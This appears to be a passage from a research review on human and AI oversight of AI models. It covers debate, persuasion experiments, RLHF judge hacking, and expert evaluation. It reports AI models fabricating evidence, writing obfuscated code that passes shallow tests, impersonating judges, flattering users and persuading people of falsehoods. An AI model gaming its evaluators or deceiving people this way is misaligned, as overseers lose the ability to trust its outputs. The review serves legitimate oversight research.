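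When the sides are assigned, the first requirement becomes that the debaters know more about the question than the judge. Otherwise, the honest debater has nothing useful to add. The harder coding questions only partly met this requirement, because honest models made mistakes too. Carro and colleagues' debates probably met it easily. Participants began at 48%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85% when it answered directly, which suggests that the stronger debaters knew most of the answers. Yet participants improved by only 10 points, little more than a quarter of the gap, so most of the debaters' knowledge did not reach them.

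The second requirement could plausibly explain this. Judges did best, at 84% to 88%, in the story debates of Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, where they could be certain quotations were genuine, and worst on unfamiliar science, where they could verify nothing. But those experiments also differed in how much practice judges had, how long the debates were and how difficult the questions were, and none measured how much checking people did. The human results are therefore consistent with this requirement but do not test it.

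A direct test would give people the same debates with and without a trustworthy source, and record whether they consulted it. The coding judges had a search engine but opened, on average, less than one website per session.

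## How far can a persuasive AI mislead an untrained judge?

The AIs in the coding pilots argued badly for wrong answers and rarely fooled anyone. Other experiments have used models that argue well for either side. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a paid quiz to measure how much such a model can mislead people. They recruited 1,242 people online, of whom 888 took the quiz and 354 acted as persuaders.

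Each quiz had ten two-choice questions, drawn from trivia, common illusions and forecasts of future events. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and 180 of them worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with a persuader. Half were paired with another participant, who earned money for persuading them, and half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. These quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

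| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude's wrong advice therefore lowered quiz takers' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and the human persuaders' wrong advice lowered it by about 8. The 45.7% who took Claude's wrong advice include many who would have chosen the same answer anyway, since people working alone were wrong on 29.8% of questions. The two halves of the table don't match exactly, perhaps because some questions asked about events that had not yet happened.

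Quiz takers became readier to accept whatever a persuader told them, but as a group they were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as they had been without help. The sensitivity score, d′, measures this ability. Someone who ignored all advice and had the solo group's accuracy would reject 70.2% of wrong advice (hits) and 29.8% of right advice (false alarms), for a d′ of 0.53 + 0.53, or 1.06. Calculated from the accuracy figures, d′ with Claude was 0.13 + 0.93, also 1.06, and with human persuaders it was 1.09.

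At these rates, Claude would have to be right less than about 76% of the time for a judge to do better than someone who always accepts its advice.

In a follow-up with the language model DeepSeek v3, quiz takers' accuracy fell from 75.3% alone to 57.8% when the model argued for the wrong answer. On the types of question both studies used, they followed the model's wrong advice 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for wrong advice from the human persuaders in the first study. The model had no significant advantage over the human persuaders when it argued for the right answer.

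### Length and expressions of certainty

Claude wrote about 70 words per chat and the human persuaders about 14. Claude also used harder vocabulary, fewer hedges such as "maybe", and more words of total certainty such as "completely" and "totally". When Liu, Salvi and colleagues tested several features of the text together, only the words of total certainty helped explain Claude's advantage, accounting for about 1.4 points of it.

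That is a small part of the difference, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. They counted words without considering how the persuaders used them, so the counts may reflect some other feature of Claude's writing. DeepSeek used these words more often than Claude did but was less persuasive. Expressed conviction plausibly matters, since confident wording also made readers of reasoning text report fewer errors, but length and certainty don't explain the whole difference.

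### Learning whom to trust

Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each further question, almost entirely because people became less willing to follow its wrong advice. The human persuaders' success stayed the same throughout.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this kind of learning. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the participants were psychology students and the adviser was GPT-4.5. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.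 Some participants were told the right answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

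The first two experiments used a question on which the participant had little confidence, and the adviser's final answer was right about half the time. The third made the adviser's task harder by using the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser's final answer was always wrong.

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference to whether participants followed its advice. This held even in the third experiment, where 48% followed the adviser that had always been wrong and 38% followed the one that had always been right, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With feedback, participants learned to discount the bad adviser, though only partly when they were unsure of their own answer.

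Feedback can also make a reliable AI's occasional mistakes more damaging. In the third experiment, 67% of the people who had learned from feedback that their adviser was reliable gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of those who had the same adviser but no feedback. The people given feedback had learned which adviser to trust, but that did not help them notice that its answer was wrong this time.

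Participants trusted the AI even before it had a track record with them. In the fourth experiment, where the AI was GPT-5, participants who disagreed with it in the first conversation adopted its answer 83% of the time.

These results seem to conflict with the quiz, in which people became warier of Claude as they went along. This may be because the quiz takers were right 70% of the time on their own, so they could often recognise a bad argument. The students in the first two experiments of Jones and colleagues averaged 49%, no better than guessing. After quiz takers had held firmly to a right answer despite Claude's wrong advice, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Another possible reason is that the quiz was longer than the other experiments and, unlike them, paid for accuracy.

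People may follow an adviser even when they notice that it is unreliable. In the first experiment, participants rated the adviser that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% had just adopted its answer. They were about as likely to think it had made honest mistakes as to think someone had told it to mislead them. This matters for oversight because someone who takes deliberate deception for an honest mistake is unlikely to report it as deception.

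### Does the truth have an advantage?

If true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, untrained judges have some protection even from a very persuasive AI. The quiz provided little evidence that true claims have this advantage. Claude's wrong advice lowered accuracy by 15 points and its right advice raised it by 12, but people who start at 70% accuracy have more room to get worse than to get better. On the scale used to calculate d′, the two effects were the same size.

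Jones and colleagues found that the AI won more often when it argued for the truth, and that this advantage was larger when the listener was more confident in their own answer. They combined 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its past record could not have affected the comparison. The AI won 81% of the conversations in which it argued for the truth and 71% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. The estimated advantage was about one percentage point for participants who had been 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident.

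Most of that difference came from participants who were right, who were much harder to persuade the more confident they were. Participants who saw only a one-line message naming the supposed answer showed no such pattern, so the discussion may have helped confident people find flaws. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right. Before any advice, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

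The AI sometimes gave up a false position, which also helped the truth. One puzzle was to work out when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day nine, and a model told to argue for day five admitted the mistake in 54% of conversations. Across the experiments, models gave up false positions in 8% of conversations and true ones in only one of 1,467. Without the conversations in which the AI gave up its position, the overall advantage for truth fell just short of statistical significance. The advantage might be smaller with a model that never gave up, although some models may have done so because the participant had argued well.

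In the fourth experiment, some participants discussed the questions with another participant instead of an AI. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, participants ended with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In the final conversation, human advisers won 65% of the time when defending a true answer and 33% when defending a false one, while the AI won 78% and 63%. This suggests that people have more trouble than AI defending falsehoods, but the difference between the 32-point gap for humans and the 15-point gap for the AI was not statistically significant.

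The human advisers were at a disadvantage because they had no special knowledge of the subject. Even when assigned a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One human adviser said that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. A good track record raised the AI's success in the final conversation from 55% to 90% but barely helped the human advisers, perhaps because their explanations were unconvincing even when their answers were right.

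### Larger studies of false beliefs

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the same question on beliefs outside the classroom in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. An AI fact-checking tool rated 91% of these theories false.

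In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects was not significant, and the ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results. Participants also thought the arguments for the theories were stronger than those against them. However, large changes in belief were more often toward the truth, as 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

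Newer models could mislead people too. When instructed to argue for the theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points.

Many of the AI's misleading statements were true. Even in the quarter of conversations where its statements were most accurate, its arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments. The model could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. Readers of reasoning text struggle to notice omissions, and a judge who checked every statement might miss them too and accept a false conclusion.

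Research on political opinions also suggests that the amount of apparent evidence matters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the most persuasive setups produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. But conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI arguing against conspiracy theories was much less effective than usual when told not to use evidence or reasoned counterargument. Halving the length of its replies did not make it much less effective. If people respond to the facts an AI offers but cannot check them during the conversation, invented or selected facts may persuade them nearly as well as a fair account.

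### Flattery and effortful thinking

Jones and colleagues used another AI model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. When an AI adviser that disagreed with a participant flattered them in its first message, its odds of winning were about 2.5 times as high. The comparison accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation, so it is less likely that the AI was only responding to people who already seemed willing to agree. However, the experiments did not assign flattery at random, so we can't conclude that it caused the agreement. Flattery is also not essential to persuasion. GPT-5 was highly persuasive even though it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

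People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were harder to persuade. The AI's success rate was about four percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the trait. Participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. The participants were students who rated their own knowledge, and few called themselves advanced, so this result is weak evidence about real experts.

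Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether the argument was true or false, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade in both cases.

### Do warnings and corrections help?

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. An AI argued about housing policy or other political questions, and some participants first read a short notice saying that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Without the notice, participants' opinions changed by an average of about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The notice roughly halved that change.

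The experiments measured opinions on questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they cannot show whether the warning made people more accurate. If a warning halved the effect of both right and wrong advice from Claude in the quiz, accuracy would be about 76% with right advice and 63% with wrong advice. If Claude was right 90% of the time, people who had read the warning would score about 75% overall, compared with about 80% for people who had not. The warning would improve overall accuracy only if Claude was right less than about 55% of the time. A general warning is useful against an AI set up to mislead, but could make people less accurate with one that is usually right.

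Warnings do not always work. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on their conspiracy beliefs. That notice did not raise the possibility of bias in the same way, and the subject was a factual belief rather than a political opinion. Either difference could explain the contrast. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot tried to steer shoppers towards sponsored products. Even when the researchers labelled these products and told shoppers in advance that the chatbot would promote some items, 55.5% of shoppers chose one, compared with 26.8% when a chatbot simply listed the sponsored products first.

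Specific corrections worked better. After the misleading conversations in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, a second AI told participants that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its original level. In another experiment, the researchers told the persuading AI to use only accurate information. Arguments for the theories then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguments against them still lowered it by 11. Both remedies depend on someone other than the judge. Correction needs an adviser that knows which claims were false, and the accuracy instruction needs a developer or operator who wants the AI to be truthful.

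### Rhetorical tricks in a debate

Debate provides such a second adviser. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debaters can still win by exploiting weaknesses in human judgment.

The experiment used four short detective stories about minor crimes, such as a missing necklace. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had found most suspicious. Both AIs had to rely on facts from the story. The 369 judges each read one debate without seeing the story or asking questions, and earned a bonus for choosing the real culprit.

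Some debates were plain. In the others, one side used one of four devices:

- anchoring, which keeps returning to the facts it presented first;
- a logical fallacy, such as treating two possibilities as the only ones;
- professional or legal jargon that adds no information;
- extra length and supporting detail.

The researchers rewrote one side's later speeches and left the other side's words unchanged. They gave each device to the truthful side in some debates and the untruthful side in others, so they could separate the device's effect from the effect of being right.

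Judges chose the first speaker's side 66.9% of the time when that side used a device, and 49.7% when the opponent used one. The average shift towards the side with the device was half this gap, or 8.6 points. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the experiment cannot show which of them worked. Puzzlingly, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time in plain debates, more often than when that speaker used a device. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this may be chance.

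The researchers tested each debate on six AI judges and kept it only if the device swayed at least one of them and pushed none the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from devices that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and an ordinary long or jargon-filled argument might have less effect. Still, an AI could select its arguments in the same way to win a debate.

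The unaltered opponent also could not respond to the device, because its speeches came from the plain debate. A debater who could point out the false choice or empty jargon to the judge might undo some of the effect.

Just under 30% of judges correctly named the side that had used a device, and 11% identified the device. About 55% reported seeing bias in the altered debates, but 49% also reported it in the plain ones. People who named the right side were less likely to have voted for it (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Judges answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have thought the side they had rejected was the biased one.

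### Speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. However, the truthful side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may simply have been harder.

There is some evidence for each explanation. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another, so the stories differed considerably. But when reading the plain debates, the six AI judges did slightly better on the two stories in which the truthful side spoke second, which makes it less likely that those stories were harder in every respect. Running each story in both orders would settle the question.

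These debates were a poor way to find the truth. Judges were right only about 51% of the time even when neither side used a device. The devices left this average almost unchanged because they helped the truthful side as often as the untruthful side. The paper's figures imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the truthful side used a device and 43% when the untruthful side did.

### When confidence is a useful signal

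The 107 judges of the detective stories who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, so an overseer who acted only on confident verdicts would have done badly. After the debates run by Carro and colleagues, however, higher confidence did go with higher accuracy.

A likely reason is that the detective stories contained more misleading evidence. Suppose 70% of judges solve one story, but only 30% solve another because its clues point to the wrong suspect. If confident judges are the ones most swayed by the clues, 80% of them might solve the first story and 20% the second. Confidence would then be related to accuracy within each story, but across both stories confident judges would be right half the time, like everyone else. The researchers chose innocent suspects who looked guilty, which makes this kind of error more likely.

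Other results fit this explanation. In Khan and colleagues' story debates, most verdicts were right, and confident verdicts were right more often. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people often get wrong, and only 55% of the answers their participants gave with at least 90% confidence were right. But the experiments also differed in other ways. People judging a debate about real science may already know a relevant fact, which is impossible when the debate is about a fictional theft. The confidence scales differed too, and no experiment has varied these features one at a time.

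Persuasion can make judges' confidence a less useful sign that they are right. In the detective debates, more confident judges were more likely to have chosen the side with the device, though this trend was barely significant. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, some judges with mainstream views began with the wrong answer and kept it. Their confidence rose by 20.0% after a consultancy and by 9.9% after a debate. Before relying on confident verdicts, an overseer would need to use questions with known answers to check whether people's first impressions are usually right on that kind of question.

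## What happens when an AI is trained on untrained people's approval?

The persuasive AIs in the quiz and conspiracy experiments argued for wrong answers because researchers told them to. Training an AI on people's approval can have a similar effect without any such instruction.

In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict raters' verdicts, and training leads the AI to give more of the kinds of answer that the reward model scores highly. If raters consistently prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the AI learns to give more answers of that kind too, which is how judge hacking arises.

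### How training magnifies a bias

Suppose a model answers a medical question correctly in 70% of its replies, saying "probably" and noting what is uncertain. In the other 30%, it gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and a tidy explanation. Suppose also that raters shown one of each prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time.

Reward models commonly set the difference between two answers' scores equal to the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Here the wrong answer scores higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of training in which

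new frequency of an answer ∝ old frequency × e^(β × score)

where β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. Each unit of β therefore multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5. The table compares these raters with a group who prefer the right answer, but only 55% of the time.

| Training pressure (β) | Wrong answers if 60% of raters prefer them | Wrong answers if 45% of raters prefer them |
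|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 26% |
| 5 | 76% | 14% |
| 10 | 96% | 5% |

Both groups are poor at judging a single pair of answers, and they differ by only 15 percentage points. But training on one group's judgements produces a model that is nearly always wrong, while training on the other's produces one that is nearly always right. A judge who is used once does harm in proportion to the number of errors, but when training optimises against the judge's verdicts, the direction of the errors on each kind of question matters more. Raters who are right about most subjects can still make a model worse on the one subject where they favour the wrong answer.

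Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. They added false beliefs to factual questions and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with each belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the team then generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more replies increased agreement with the false belief on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

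Raters who don't hold the false belief may still favor a reply that agrees with it, because they prefer the more supportive reply. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may hold the false belief. They did not test this, but ordinary chatbot users rate the answers to their own questions.

### An experiment with human evaluators

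The best-known test of judge hacking with human judges is Wen, Zhong and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). The team trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

The reading evaluators were 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. They were fairly close to lay judges, though the researchers had dropped ten others after a practice round, particularly people who agreed blindly with the model. The programming evaluators were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who had experience in the programming language, so they were not lay judges. They had ten minutes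 to read and run each program.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators usually tried two or three simple tests, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

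| | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper reports the first and last increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators approved about 60% more of the wrong answers. The models hardly improved at the tasks. In the first row, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught on the reading task fell from 59% to 35%, so testing raters on a model before it is trained may greatly overstate how many errors they will catch afterwards.

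Evaluators seemed to try at least as hard when judging the trained models. The readers used their full three minutes with both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued consistently for one answer, while the earlier model sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs that passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set, but evaluators easily found its mistake.

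As a check, the team trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. Accuracy rose, and these models' wrong answers misled people much less.

### Was the training realistic?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the reading experiment's code. The code cut the passages so short during training that about 87% of questions became unanswerable, and it never gave the reward models the passages. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by sounding convincing.

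They repeated the training that used public votes, this time with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but shortened its passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on more than the shortened passages.

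*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts, and that real raters do not have time to check long ones. The second point is a fair description of much human rating. But a developer would normally let the model itself read the passage, and the original paper presented its training as standard practice.

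The critics did not rerun the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, where the cuts were milder. They would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the programming result. People still approved more wrong answers from the trained models, but it is unclear how often normal training would produce such models. The risk is probably greatest when the right answer is hard for the model to find and for raters to recognise.

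### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The company had already acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is the developer's early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings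 from that of the other changes.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. Because the trial relied on users' approval, it was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too good at winning it.

### What wins votes on public ranking sites

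On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The votes feed a widely cited ranking, and developers can also train on them, as Wen and colleagues did. Nobody checks whether voters know the subject, and a vote records only which answer the voter preferred.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on models that search the web. Longer answers and answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, an AI checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The association with winning was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, where zero means no association. Voters apparently gave credit for citations without checking them.

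*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern among 102 researchers who compared answers to scientific questions and had access to the sources. These participants preferred answers with fewer citations, and length made no significant difference. The questions and models also differed between the studies, so expertise may not be the only reason for the contrast.

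In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) also found that presentation was linked to winning. They studied 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a site run by the French government. After accounting for which model wrote each answer, they found that answers with more bold text, greater length or more varied vocabulary won more often. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to about 53%. Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

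However, the adjusted ranking did not match independent tests of ability any better. Its correlation with a broad index of capability was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the raw ranking. Better models may format their answers more clearly, in which case bold text is partly a sign of quality. It would then be a reasonable clue for someone choosing between two existing models, but a poor target for training, because a model can add bold text without improving its answer.

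Voters' standards also change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024. A developer who combines old and new ratings should therefore trust comparisons more than verdicts of "good" or "bad".

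### Adding a critic during training

If a model improves its score by hiding mistakes, developers could reward a second model for exposing them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this form of debate at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces human raters.

The team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge decided. If the judge gave the solver a reward of *r*, between 0 and 1, the critic received 1 − *r*. The team knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

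Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without one and training on the right answers. Avoiding the later decline may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer who does not know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

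In the ordinary version, the solver learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them less than a third of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These tricks did not develop in the debate version.

The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to quibble with them because it earned no reward for agreeing. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic made up quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge.

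### Does a better judge prevent hacking?

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on grade-school mathematics in 12 pairings with AI judges. Each judge saw the problem and the solution but not the right answer, and the reward depended on the judge's confidence that the solution was correct. The table shows four of the pairings for the smaller model, with judges listed by size in billions of parameters.

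| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 33% | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, 1 | 33% | 2% | 62% | 100% |

No pairing of model and judge raised average accuracy by more than four points at any stage. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judges' approval, the larger model gained about five points. The smaller model made no clear gain even then, so its failure to improve under the judges is not evidence against them. However, it had collapsed when trained with the weakest judges, and it did not collapse when rewarded for correct answers.

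Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less, but by late in training even the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. In one of these answers, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A larger lead over the model did not clearly protect a judge. In two comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, though 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of a judge's lead from that of its own ability.

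### From AI judges to people

Both experiments used AI judges, and people differ from them in ways that could help. Human raters disagree with one another, and they can discuss a suspicious pattern or change their standards. They would probably notice a solution that impersonated the judge. But people also tire, and those who cannot solve a problem themselves may resemble Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' weakened judge more than the standard one, which could solve about two thirds of the problems.

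RLHF also resembles these experiments more closely than it first appears. The model is usually trained against a reward model, which may stay fixed while training exploits its weaknesses. Some of these weaknesses don't come from the raters, and people who look at the resulting answers will notice something is wrong. Others are errors the reward model learned from the raters. The same kind of people will not catch those errors when they rate the trained model, because they will approve of the answers for the same reasons as before.

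## Would experts, training or AI assistance do better?

If lay raters approve of the errors that training has taught a model to make, an obvious remedy is to replace the raters with experts. The classic evidence for this comes from GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry released by Rein and colleagues in 2023. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 scored 39% on the hardest part of the set.

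In 2023, specialists judged such questions much better than outsiders with a search engine, and also did better than a leading model. Specialists have since largely lost their advantage over leading models on questions with definite answers.

### When the model corrects the experts

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day, and a specialist in a neighbouring field would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right without human hints, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

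At first the model seemed to have failed several more problems, but the researchers went back to the physicists who had supplied them and found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in six existing collections of physics problems. Physicists audited the cases that had counted as errors and found that faults in the collections accounted for 63% of them. Often the model was right and the official solution was wrong.

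The physicists could still recognise their mistakes once someone pointed them out, so their expertise remained useful for settling disputes. But they rechecked their answers only where the model disagreed, so a mistake that both had made would have passed as correct.

Expertise matters more when judging weaker models. On a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, two of the other models that Chandra and colleagues tested copied formulas from a published paper about five dimensions. The researchers thought some of the weaker models' errors would be obvious to an expert. A lay judge who looked up the paper would find the formulas were genuine and might trust the answer more.

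### Specialists who are wrong together

Physicists can at least work a problem through and see where they went wrong, but people in other professions have less chance to do so. Companies often test two versions of a web page by showing them to randomly chosen visitors and seeing which brings in more sales or sign-ups. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 people with at least two years' experience running such tests to predict the winner in 50 of them. All 50 had statistically significant results, and each version won in half of them.

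The specialists were right 48.5% of the time. Taking the majority's answer did not help, as it was right on 24 of the 50 tests, and the answers they felt most confident about were right 49.3% of the time. Yet they agreed with one another far more often than chance would produce. If the correlation between two specialists' answers is ρ, the opinions of *n* specialists are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

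independent opinions. Here ρ was 0.54, so the 15 specialists were worth about 1.8. They seem to have shared a theory of what makes a good web page, and the theory did not predict what visitors did.

Dooskin's company sells an AI tool for this task, so it has an interest in showing that people are bad at it. But the result fits an earlier survey, cited by Dooskin, in which more than 200 practitioners averaged 2.3 correct predictions out of 8 despite the offer of a prize. The specialists were forecasting an outcome and had no argument to check, so this is only indirect evidence about how experts read AI reasoning. It does show that experience and consensus don't make predictions reliable when the material contains little information about the answer.

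### Experts checking an AI's scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides a more direct test. The researchers recruited 12 graduates with teaching experience to rate 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters first scored every video alone. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. In the instructions, the researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify what it said. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away from the original.

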